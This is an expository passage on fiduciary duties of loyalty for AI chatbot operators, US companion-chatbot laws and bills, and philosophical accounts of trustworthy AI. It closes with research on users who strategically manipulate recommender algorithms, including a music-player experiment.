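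Their last major objection is that the proposal does not address market power. They trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model combined with its dominance, and worry that fiduciary duties would take the place of stronger reforms. Balkin answers that the duties are no substitute for competition law, and that more competition may fail to protect privacy or even weaken it. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Balkin proposes that, in return for this protection, platforms be required to accept fiduciary duties, let other services that accept the duties connect to theirs, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

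A ride-matching app that dominates its city illustrates Khan and Pozen's concern. If the company openly charges everybody a high fare, it betrays no one's confidence, and a duty of loyalty might do nothing for riders, who need a competing app. The duty would help with practices riders cannot see, such as a fare formula that uses a rider's history to estimate how desperate she is. A duty of loyalty and measures to increase competition therefore address different problems. Legal argument cannot settle whether legislators who passed one would lose interest in the other, because that depends on politics.

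In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have put the proposal into federal law. William Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the idea shaped academic debate but never took hold in law.

### Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose legislation that would impose a duty of loyalty on companies that people trust with their data and online experiences. Such a company would have to act in those people's best interests, to the extent that they had exposed themselves to the company. It could not process data or design digital tools in ways that conflicted with those interests.

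Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty covers design, which makes it broader than a privacy rule. For example, it could apply to a video app's autoplay feature, which may keep people up past midnight without disclosing anything about them.

The words about exposure limit the duty. A map app that knows where a driver is would owe her loyalty over her location and route, but not over her pension. This limited duty fits the form "A trusts B to do X".

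Richards and Hartzog frame the duty in terms of users' best interests, so a company could still make money from its users, provided it did not act against those interests to do so. That standard is vague enough that a designer would not know whether autoplay is allowed. Richards and Hartzog would therefore add more specific rules under the general duty, on matters such as collecting data and influencing people.

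### Chatbots that act as advisers

In April 2026 Marks argued that Balkin was right about fiduciary law but applied it to the wrong technology. Digital platforms lacked a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation from users, and the vulnerability that comes from trust. AI systems, which companies now market as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, encourage all three.

Marks would have courts consider how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users in fact rely on it. The cases range from products sold as filling a fiduciary's role to systems to which users attribute an authority the systems were never presented as having. A chatbot marketed as a therapist would be an easy case for imposing a fiduciary duty. A recipe assistant would normally fall well outside such a duty, even if one user started asking it about her divorce.

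Even the recipe assistant might give rise to a fiduciary duty. Marks thinks a chatbot's own output can help create the duty, which no earlier technology could do. If the assistant tells the user that it understands her situation and will look after her interests, the company that deployed it may have taken on duties it never intended to accept. Those duties would extend only to what the system in effect undertook to do. They would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, but would not make the company her lawyer. Marks also thinks that standard terms of service should not be able to disclaim these duties, and that courts could apply them now without new legislation.

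Much of the law depends on intent, which causes problems when the speaker is a program. According to Marks, Balkin and the law professor Ian Ayres describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They propose judging these systems by objective standards in place of a mental state, including fiduciary standards where a system performs a fiduciary's functions. Loyalty suits this approach quite well, because a court can find that the investment adviser broke the no-conflict rule without deciding what she was thinking when she recommended Fund B. It would not need to decide what a chatbot was thinking either. Marks accepts the objective standards but objects that Ayres and Balkin assume an answer to the prior question of when a system should count as performing a fiduciary's functions.

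Erickson bases the duty of loyalty on human-like design, arguing that a company that builds a chatbot to behave like an attentive adviser should accept an adviser's obligations. In Erickson's example, a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that has taken funding from payday lenders. At present the chatbot could favour the lenders without telling her. A chatbot designed as a fiduciary would have to disclose the funding, and it might decline to answer if the conflict of interest was serious enough.

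The companies that design and deploy a chatbot can owe a duty of loyalty. Erickson expects critics to object that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer or a stove, and that tools have no duties. Placing the duty on the companies seems enough to meet this objection, because a chatbot, unlike a hammer, has an operator who can change its advice overnight.

### Engagement as a conflict of interest

Lange's August 2026 paper applies the no-conflict rule to the way companies train and tune AI assistants. The operator (Lange's term is "developer", meaning whoever controls the system) decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users cannot check these decisions, and they come to depend on them as they share more over weeks and months. The operator makes its undertaking by designing a system that expresses attentiveness and concern and so invites people to rely on it.

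Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing. Whether an operator qualifies depends on what the assistant is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. The operator of a general-purpose assistant can qualify if someone uses the assistant for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal details. All operators that qualify owe the same duties, but they must do more to meet them for a companion chatbot than for a productivity tool.

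Suppose a user is talking to a companion chatbot at one in the morning. The chatbot could suggest that she get some sleep, or it could ask her an intriguing question. If the operator has trained it to maximise minutes of use, it will tend to ask the question. The operator earns more when she stays, and it controls what the chatbot tells her, so it is in the same position as the adviser with the commission. For Lange, the conflict is a breach of loyalty whether or not staying up harms her.

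Lange objects to only some measures of user behaviour. Loyalty requires optimising for signals that track how much users benefit. Satisfaction ratings track this imperfectly, since people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and using them is at first a matter of competence. It becomes disloyal if the operator knows that the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Optimising for engagement measures that serve retention or revenue creates a full conflict of interest.

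Lange ranks the three responses that fiduciary law offers to a conflict of interest. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible. Otherwise she must neutralise it, so that it does not affect her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity. An operator might try to neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the assistant's behaviour, but Lange doubts that this is enough with current methods. One can separate an adviser's commission from her advice, but in a commercial assistant the measure of engagement is closely tied to what the training optimises.

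Taken literally, this would condemn much of the industry, and the argument may be too quick. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more when a case drags on, yet the law allows hourly billing, which the client knows about and has agreed to. A company that charges a monthly subscription and hopes for renewals looks similar. Lange says that operators may make a profit, and that loyalty only forbids them to put their commercial interest above the user's. Applying that test requires finding out whether engagement shaped the assistant at users' expense, which is much harder than finding a payment from a fund manager. The closest equivalent to the bank record would be a list of the measures the operator used to train and adjust the system.

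In another of Lange's cases, an operator makes its assistant push back on users more often because it thinks this is good for them. It announces the change, gives its reasons, and expects to lose engagement. The operator is loyal, careful and candid, but Lange thinks it still breaches the duty of good faith, because users did not authorise the operator to change the assistant to fit its own view of what is good for them. Many people would find this too demanding, but someone who had set up her assistant to answer briefly and without comment would have a reasonable complaint if it began to lecture her.

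### What chatbot laws and bills require

No enacted US chatbot law appears to contain a general duty of loyalty. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills last updated on 23 June 2026, labels only North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 a "Duty of Loyalty" bill, and that bill had not advanced since its introduction in 2025. The tracker describes each bill in one line, so it could omit a similar clause inside a longer statute.

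The enacted laws mostly deal with disclosure and specific dangers. California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that users are talking to a chatbot, to have protocols against harmful content such as material about suicide, and to report to the state every year (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that enacted companion chatbot rules in 2026, and all of the enacted laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

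Some provisions come closer to loyalty. Utah's HB 452 restricts advertising within chatbot conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots but promised a new one "in the best interests of children and their future". The promise was a statement of policy and put no duty on operators.

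Marks would let a company present its chatbot as an adviser and then hold the company to an adviser's duties. Colorado's law takes almost the opposite approach. The official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* says that operators may not state that a chatbot's output is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. A company that obeys makes fewer explicit promises to its users, who might then find it harder to argue that it owes them loyalty.

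The North Carolina General Assembly's bill comes closest to a fiduciary duty of loyalty. Its first part, the *Chatbot Licensing Act*, would require health chatbots to have a licence. Its second part would forbid covered companies to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests", which is very close to Richards and Hartzog's wording. The second part would apply to companies with more than $100,000 in yearly revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States, except government bodies and some educational and research services.

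More specifically, a company would have to detect and respond to emergencies in which a user intends to harm herself or others, and put users' safety above its other interests. If its chatbot offered companionship or emotional support, or held extended human-like conversations, the company would have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, even if that reduced engagement. It could not mislead users into thinking the chatbot was human, influence them towards results against their best interests, or collect information in a way that conflicted with those interests.

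The bill defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention" to the company. This definition specifies which interests count, but not what serves them. The main duty also refers to "trusting parties" in the plural, so it is unclear whether a design that helps most users but harms a few would breach it.

Neither the January version nor the June revision of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) contains a duty of loyalty. The bill is model text for legislators, written on behalf of three American advocacy groups. It treats chatbots as products, so it follows the law on faulty goods. Companies would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury", and would be liable to injured users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot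 Act* (2026), likewise combines specific prohibitions with liability for injury and imposes no duty of loyalty in its operative sections.

Liability for injury is stricter than fiduciary law in one way, because even careful companies would have to pay. But it applies only once someone is injured, while the investment adviser was in breach as soon as she gave conflicted advice. The model bill partly addresses this with specific bans. Companies could not use chat logs to choose or tailor advertisements, sell the logs, or imply that a licensed professional or a "certified financial fiduciary" backed an answer. The June version would also require them to disable, for users under 18, design features that create an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence or compulsive use. For adults, they would have to assess those risks and publish information about them.

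Suppose a chatbot replaces the investment adviser and recommends Fund B because the fund's manager pays the chatbot's operator. Under the traditional fiduciary rule, that is a breach unless the user gave informed consent. The North Carolina bill would probably prohibit this if Fund B was a bad choice for the user. If Fund B suited her, the operator could argue that there was no significant conflict with her best interests. The model bill would probably forbid the recommendation either way, since the operator would be using her question to decide what to advertise. But a recommendation counts as an advertisement under that bill only if payment or something else of value passes between the operator and the brand. The ban on advertising might therefore not apply if the operator owned Fund B and recommended it to earn the fees, as Schwab profited from its clients' cash.

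## Whether a system or only its operator can be trustworthy

The chatbot laws and bills put duties on companies, not chatbots. Some philosophers similarly think that only the people behind a system, or perhaps the company, can be trustworthy. In their view, a map app can be accurate, fast and secure, but it can only be reliable because it has no motives and cannot answer for its mistakes.

### The objection that software is only reliable

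*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) makes this argument about programs that diagnose patients. It starts from the difference between trust and reliance. For example, a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but a man with a chronic illness trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years.

Hatherley draws on existing theories of trust for two explanations of the difference. One is that the doctor has the right motives, such as goodwill towards her patient. The other is that she has an obligation to treat him, so he could blame her for neglecting it. A diagnostic program has no motives, and if it misses a cancer we blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that we can no more trust the program than we can trust the sun to rise, and prefers the term "reliable AI".

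The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, but considers the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), he also saw the term as a tool for "ethics washing", in which an organisation professes ethical standards without acting on them.

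### Does trustworthiness need motives?

In a passage that Hatherley quotes, Hardin also refuses to say that he would trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests. This follows from his account of trust as encapsulated interest. When a rider deletes a ride-matching app, the company loses her future fares but the program loses nothing. Accounts that base trust on goodwill also exclude software.

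*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an example from Ryan, another critic, that seems to show why motives matter. A sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears social sanctions. The women may consider him reliable but would hardly call him trustworthy.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Katherine Hawley denies that motives or goodwill separate trust from reliance. On her view, I trust you with a task if I think you are committed to it and I rely on you to keep that commitment. The employer could then be trustworthy in how he treats his staff, provided he keeps the commitments that come with his role. That sounds too generous, but the employees are partly worried about what he would do if nobody were watching, and his motives are at least evidence of whether he will go on keeping his commitments. With software,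 the closest evidence is what the operator has optimised it for.

Some researchers think "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude towards software, because people often treat software as if it had intentions. This shows that users can have an attitude like trust towards a chatbot, but not that the chatbot has any motives that could make the attitude correct.

### Who answers for a mistake?

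The premise about answerability looks stronger. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) defines accountability as the obligation to report one's conduct to an authority and justify it. The people or organisations that develop or deploy a system must be able to explain themselves to a court, supervisor or auditor that can question and judge them. A chatbot can generate an explanation, but a court that finds the explanation inadequate can fine only the company.

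It is not obvious that a company can be trustworthy either. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley suggests that reliability may be all we need from groups, and compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy, although none of them personally vouches for the reading. If the statement is false, we can resent whoever was responsible without knowing who they are, just as we resent whoever writes graffiti on our door.

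Hawley thinks we need the word "trustworthy" for individuals because they have no general obligation to be reliable in every way that matters to us, whereas we can require this of public institutions. The contrast is less convincing for private operators, because nobody expects a dating app to be reliable in every way that matters to its users. We still need to know what the company has committed to. Bennett (2023) replies to Hawley in *Trusting groups* that groups can have commitments and act on them, and so can be trusted. This seems right about Schwab. The company told clients how it set their cash allocations, and clients could reasonably resent the company as well as whoever wrote the advertisements.

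### Commitments made on a system's behalf

Hawley's account alone does not imply that software can be trustworthy. Commitments can be implicit, trivial or part of a role, but a bookshelf has none. Hawley says it is always a mistake to trust "a tent, a trout, or a turkey".

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) extends the idea to software. It calls the commitment a contract and defines an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if the model can maintain it. A person trusts the model to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of people of different races. The word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so the developer holds a commitment that the system may or may not be able to keep.

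Suppose a company promises that its app will flag 95% of melanomas in photographs of moles. If the app flags only 80%, it is untrustworthy in that respect. The company is untrustworthy too if it made the promise without testing the app properly, even if it meant well. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, counts "terribly nice" people who overestimate their abilities as untrustworthy.

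Hatherley could reply that the ability to keep a contract is just reliability. That is largely true of the software, but the contract specifies which kinds of reliability somebody owes the user. The company owes its users the 95%, whereas the homeowner who reliably left every Monday owed the burglar nothing. Calling the app trustworthy is then shorthand for a claim about both the company's promise and the app's performance, and that claim doesn't require the app to have motives.

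A user can also decline to rely on a promise without distrusting whoever made it. In an example from *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Hilary fully expects an online shop to keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys the present from a local business to support it. Hawley's original definition would count her as distrusting the online shop. The paper revises the definition so that people who hold back count as distrusting only if they do so because they doubt that the other party can be relied on. By the same reasoning, a company cannot infer distrust merely from people not using its app.

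### Trustworthiness profiles

Most systems have several commitments, and their ability to meet them changes over time. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the set of commitments a system's "trustworthiness profile" and adds a function that measures how well the system meets them at time t. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only commitment is to maintain accuracy above 90%. The function's value is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. The cut-offs are a choice, and these give the same score to a system that is right 71% of the time and one that is right 89% of the time.

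Ferrario counts two AI systems as the same system only if they have the same function, profile and level. Suppose two hospitals buy copies of a tool that finds small fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often on carefully chosen data, while the other does so rarely and with little testing. Once the copies' levels differ, Ferrario no longer counts them as the same system, even though they share a brand name. Whether or not one accepts this as metaphysics, a surgeon's experience with one copy may be poor evidence about the other, as may a user's experience with an app about the version installed overnight.

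### Warranted trust

Users can trust a trustworthy system for irrelevant reasons. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is an AI model with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions were worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model always performs well.

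The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, change how trustworthy the system is, and measure trust again. Suppose users of the mole app rate their trust at 8 out of 10, and researchers then give them a version that misses far more melanomas, to try on photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed. If the rating falls to 4, much of the trust depended on the app's performance, but if it falls only to 7.8, nearly all of it came from something else.

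The experiment is less useful when users cannot see that a promise has been broken. If the app secretly began selling photographs, ratings would stay the same. Jacovi and Miller allow users to base their trust on an expert's opinion instead. Trust in a privacy promise could therefore be warranted if it rests on an auditor who would have noticed and reported the sales, but whether the auditor deserves trust is a question about people.

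### A feed that keeps its promises

Suppose the operator of a video feed publicly commits to labelling every advertisement, never selling viewing histories, keeping the service online 99.9% of the time, recommending videos as accurately for women as for men, and predicting with at least 90% accuracy whether a user will finish a video. Auditors confirm that the operator keeps all five commitments. But the operator has trained the feed to maximise viewing time, and several nights a week the feed keeps a woman watching until 2 a.m. when she wants to be asleep by midnight.

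The feed is trustworthy to all five contracts, and the woman's trust in them is warranted if it comes from the audits. Keeping the promise about accuracy makes things worse for her, because better predictions help the feed find the video she will not turn off.

One of Hawley's own cases, which *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes, suggests that the feed is not untrustworthy, because its operator never promised to protect anyone's sleep. In the case, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where nobody has promised, even implicitly, to respect anyone's life. Hawley says that if one shoots the other, he displays many vices, but untrustworthiness is not one of them.

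A defender of the account could answer that the operator has made an implicit commitment. A row of videos headed "Recommended for you" suggests that somebody chose them for the user's benefit, and a legal duty of loyalty might create a commitment regardless of the heading. This is plausible, but it means we can no longer tell from the published list alone what the operator has promised. The operator might insist that "recommended" meant only "likely to be watched". Jacovi and Miller want developers to state their contracts openly, partly to avoid such misunderstandings, but an operator could comply by renaming the row "Videos", which would remove the commitment implied by the heading.

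Hawley recognises that people can avoid being untrustworthy by hedging and never committing themselves, and considers this a vice of its own. It is annoying in a colleague but more serious in a company that dominates its market, because users may have to accept a service that promises them almost nothing.

The operator could add a sixth promise, to recommend only videos that serve the user. The commitment account allows this, but someone would have to measure whether the recommended videos did serve the user. Jacovi and Miller point out that a test is only as good as the match between its metric and the contract, and that even fairness has several formal measures, none of which captures the whole idea. They also leave trust in the developer, including the developer's incentives, for future work, but in this case the trouble comes from the incentive to maximise viewing time.

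### Official lists of properties

Public bodies have drawn up lists of properties that a trustworthy system should have, rather than leaving operators to choose their own commitments. This approach has roots in computer security. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes a Microsoft white paper that Bill Gates mentioned in a January 2002 memo. The white paper named four pillars of trustworthiness: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity, the last of which is a property of the company rather than its software.

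The EU's expert group published its guidelines in 2019. As Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, explain, the guidelines say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and turn this into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
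- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The guidelines are not legally binding. A checklist for assessing systems against them followed in 2020.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its AI framework. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) cite the framework among the sources that have converged on reliability, safety, transparency, accountability, fairness, robustness and privacy. Such sources usually expect a system to have all these properties at once. Bosch and colleagues object that this is little help to organisations that can only partly achieve each property.

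The lists fit the commitment account quite well. Jacovi and Miller treat each EU requirement as a possible contract, so the guidelines can add promises that the operator would not have chosen. The lists also come closer to covering the harm done by the video feed. In Jacovi and Miller's breakdown, the requirements include supporting users' agency and assessing the system's impact on individuals, and an honest assessment would have to include the lost sleep.

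However, an operator can assess an impact without preventing it. Papademas and colleagues add that the guidelines provide no way to quantify trustworthiness, and that self-assessment, which is common in the field, is subjective. The feed's operator could decide for itself that two hours of lost sleep was a minor impact.

Papademas and colleagues also compare ten earlier reviews of AI ethics principles, the largest of which covered 200 sets of guidelines. Transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability recur throughout the reviews. Only two list beneficence (doing good) among the main principles they found, and none lists loyalty or avoiding conflicts of interest.

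### How researchers define the term

Mehrotra and colleagues searched the papers of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025. They found 241 that used the word "trustworthiness" and analysed the 43 that did more than mention it. The 2025 AIES papers were not yet available. The sample covers one research community, and engineers elsewhere may use the word differently.

The 43 papers had no common definition of trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues sorted their ideas into seven themes, including transparency, auditing, users' tendency to see AI as human-like, and wider effects on society. The theme of justified reliance on a system's reliability and robustness contains only three papers, including Jacovi and Miller's and Ferrario's. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, more than any other property in an international standard on trustworthiness. Safety and reliability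 appeared in three each, which is surprising given their place in the official lists.

The papers also tended to confuse trust with trustworthiness when measuring them, for example by using questionnaires or counting how often people agreed with the AI. Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the claims about trustworthiness in 34 of the 43 papers. They also complain that researchers rarely ask who sets the criteria or whose harms count. Like Metzinger, they worry that complying with a checklist may encourage ethics washing.

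### What is missing for the user

The woman who wants to be asleep by midnight could object to each school of thought for a different reason. On Hatherley's view the feed can only be reliable, but it is already very reliable at keeping her awake. Looking at the operator's motives is not enough either, because a well-meaning company could build the same feed in the mistaken belief that people watch what is good for them. The commitment account can show that the operator kept its promises, but not that it promised what she needed. The official lists cover more of what matters to her, yet none of the EU's seven requirements is that the feed leave her better off. Even the transparency that researchers emphasise might not help, since she might stay up watching even if the operator told her that the feed maximises viewing time.

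## How users change their behaviour to influence an algorithm

A woman who wants to be asleep by midnight can try to change her feed herself instead of waiting for the operator to do it. If she thinks that watching one cooking video will bring her twenty more, she can skip it, even though she would enjoy it. Other people "like" songs they hate, or open a friend's links in a spare account, to influence what an algorithm shows them later.

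Most platforms interpret their data as if users never tried to influence the algorithm. They assume that a user's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it (the exogeneity assumption). Under this assumption, a user who skips a video did not want to watch it, and would have skipped it whatever algorithm had recommended it. But if she skipped it to influence the algorithm, she might have watched it on a platform with a different algorithm.

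### A game between a user and a platform

Cen and colleagues model this situation as a repeated game between a platform and a user. The platform moves first by committing to a set of user models and an algorithm. Each user model describes a kind of user by giving the probability of every response to every item. The algorithm is a rule for choosing items given how likely each user model currently seems, and it reflects the operator's aims, such as clicks or revenue. The user knows both the models and the algorithm, and decides how she will respond to each item. In each round, the platform shows an item Z and the user responds with some behaviour B. The user then receives a payoff of U(Z, B), and the platform receives V(Z, B). The platform then updates its belief, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the user models.

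The update follows Bayes' rule, as in the example of the cooking fans. If user model i had a probability of μ(i), and gave the user's response a probability of qᵢ(B|Z), its new probability is

μ(i)·qᵢ(B|Z) / Σⱼ μ(j)·qⱼ(B|Z).

The numerator is larger for user models that made the response likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Sometimes none of the platform's user models matches the actual user, which is called misspecification. The platform then cannot find the right model however much data it collects. Instead, its belief often settles on the model that comes closest to her behaviour, judged only on the items it shows her.

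The model assumes that the user knows the algorithm perfectly. This is a strong assumption, since no TikTok user knows its algorithm that well. Cen and colleagues do not model imperfect knowledge, but they expect it would only make the harmful effects worse.

### Naive and strategic users

A naive user does what is best at each moment and ignores how the algorithm will learn from it. She clicks on what she likes and skips what she dislikes. She would do the same under any algorithm, so the exogeneity assumption holds for her.

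A strategic user changes her behaviour now to influence what the algorithm does later. For each way she could behave, she works out which belief the platform would eventually reach and what it would then show her. She chooses the behaviour with the highest long-run payoff. If a behaviour could lead the platform to any of several beliefs, she judges that behaviour by the belief that is worst for her.

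Behaving strategically takes effort, so the model subtracts a cost. The user's expected payoff is the average of

U(Z, B) − λ·d(Z)

over the items she sees. Here d(Z) measures how far her way of responding to item Z departs from the naive one. It is 0 if she responds as a naive user would and 1 if she always does something that a naive user never would. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets how much that effort costs her.

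The user's long-run payoff does not depend on how long the platform takes to learn, whereas the ride-matching company in the earlier model valued income less the later it arrived. Cen and colleagues think that people consider how platforms use their data without much regard to when the consequences will arrive. If users did discount the future, a platform could discourage strategic behaviour by waiting a few months before using new data.

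### Twenty films

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with horror films and comedies. In a version with simple numbers, a platform has ten films of each genre and uses three user models. A horror fan clicks on horror films 80% of the time and never on comedies, a comedy fan does the reverse, and an omnivore clicks on both genres 80% of the time. The platform picks a film at random 5% of the time. Otherwise it shows films in proportion to its current estimate of how likely the user is to click on them.

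The actual user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies, so she fits none of the models. Each click is worth 1 to the platform. It is worth 1 to her if she likes the film and −1 if she dislikes it. Ignoring a film is worth 0 to both.

Suppose she clicks honestly, and the platform starts by giving each user model a probability of one third. Her first click on a horror film rules out the comedy fan and leaves the other two models at 50% each. Her first click on a comedy rules out the horror fan and leaves only the omnivore, so the platform now shows her all twenty films equally often. She likes half of them, so she and the platform each get 0.5 per film shown.

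Suppose she ignores the two comedies she likes. Under the horror-fan model, she ignores a comedy with probability 1, compared with only 0.2 under the omnivore model. The first ignored comedy therefore raises the probability that she is a horror fan from 50% to 83%, and the third raises it above 99%. The feed fills with horror films, and she likes 80% of them. Her payoff is about 0.8 per film shown, or 0.78 after allowing for the films that the platform picks at random.

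The effort hardly matters in the long run. She departs from naive behaviour only when one of her two comedies appears, which now happens for 0.5% of the films shown, so the cost is 0.005λ. Strategic behaviour beats honest clicking unless λ is above 56, which is enormous when no click is worth more than 1. (This ignores the start, when she has to pass up her comedies more often.)

Even so, she would do better if the platform's user model matched her exactly. The platform could then show her mainly the ten films she likes, and she would get nearly 1 per film without ignoring any of them.

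### Why the platform may gain

The platform also gains from her strategic behaviour, because it gets about 0.8 clicks per film instead of 0.5. Her behaviour signals that horror suits her better than a mixture, and the platform's user models give her no other way to signal this.

Cen and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. If the user's payoff is the same as the platform's, and the algorithm and user models stay fixed, the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one. The same is true when, as here, the platform values every click equally while the user gains from some clicks and loses from others. They describe this strategic behaviour as a form of coordination.

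The result depends on how much the user's and the platform's interests overlap. Suppose the comedies carried expensive advertisements, so that a click on a comedy earned the platform 10. A naive user would then bring in 8 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 28 for every twenty films, or 1.4 per film. The strategic user would still bring in about 0.8 per film, so her better feed would reduce the platform's earnings.

### Why the data mislead

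A problem arises when the operator wants to change what it shows. Suppose it decides to show films with cruel or offensive scenes one-fiftieth as often, and these films are the eight horror films the user likes and the eight comedies she dislikes.

The platform classifies the user as a horror fan who clicks on 80% of horror films, whichever ones it shows. It therefore predicts that she will keep clicking on about 80% of what it shows. But the horror feed now consists mostly of the two horror films she dislikes, so if she keeps to her old strategy, she will click on only about 7% of the feed.

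But she can adapt her clicks. If the platform relearns her tastes from scratch under the new rule, her best strategy is to click only on the two comedies, so that it classifies her as a comedy fan. The comedy feed then consists mostly of those two films, and she clicks on about 93% of it. (Both figures exclude the random films.) The prediction is wrong either way, and the operator might cancel a change that would have raised both payoffs.

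If she had clicked honestly, the record would have shown which ten films she likes, and the operator could have used it to calculate how many clicks any feed would get. The operator can't do this with the record of her strategic clicks because it doesn't distinguish the two comedies she likes from the eight she dislikes.

Cen and colleagues prove that this problem can remain even when a platform has enough user models to describe almost any behaviour. Under some technical conditions, there is a user and a new algorithm very close to the old one for which the prediction is wrong by nearly as much as it could be. The proof constructs a user who is almost indifferent between two very different strategies, so a tiny change in the algorithm makes her switch. This shows that large errors are possible, but not how common such users are. For naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as the user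 models become finer, provided that the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

Adding user models can even lower the platform's payoff. A clearer example is a fussier user who likes five of the horror films and one comedy. Under the platform's three user models, fans now click on 99% of the films in their genre. If she ignores the comedy, she gets a horror feed and a payoff of about 0.5 per film, compared with all twenty films and a payoff of 0.3 if she clicks honestly.

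The operator then adds a fourth user model, an occasional viewer who clicks on half of everything. The fussy user ignores half of the horror films, which is far more typical of an occasional viewer than of someone who clicks on 99% of them. The platform now classifies her as an occasional viewer and shows her everything. To pass for a horror fan, she would have to click on at least 70% of the horror films she dislikes, which would reduce her payoff to less than 0.15 per film. She does better to click honestly, which gives her and the platform 0.3 each, down from the 0.5 they each got from the platform's earlier mistake about her.

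Cen and colleagues generalise this result, again showing only that the loss can happen. They also state that a richer set of models cannot hurt the platform when users are naive, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that it cannot hurt the platform when users' behaviour stays fixed.

An operator could instead look for signals that users do not think to manipulate. In one of Cen and colleagues' examples, Facebook notices that people choose their "likes" strategically and starts to measure how long each post stays on the screen. Once users find out, they begin to scroll strategically too. Facebook then has to look for another signal, and users have a new reason to distrust the company.

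### An experiment with a music player

Strategic behaviour is hard to detect on a real platform. If people click more after a change to the algorithm, they may be trying to steer it, or they may be getting better recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided this difficulty by building a music player that chose every song at random and varying only what they told people about it.

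Researchers recruited 750 participants online and analysed 657, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

The experiment had a 3-by-2 design. At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would study their behaviour and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study was about what music the general public likes. Before the second session, the researchers also divided participants at random into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long people listened to each song. They gave the third group no such information and asked its members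 to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

The participants' behaviour depended on what they were told, whereas a naive listener would behave the same way in all six combinations, because none of this changes how enjoyable a song is. Compared with the group given no information, those told about likes and dislikes gave 2.9 more of them on average, and those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer. These two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4, so the first gave about 1.8 times as many as the second (1.9 times in the paper's abstract).

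Expecting recommendations had an even larger effect. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. This behaviour is consistent with wanting to give an algorithm plenty to learn from, even if that makes the session less enjoyable.

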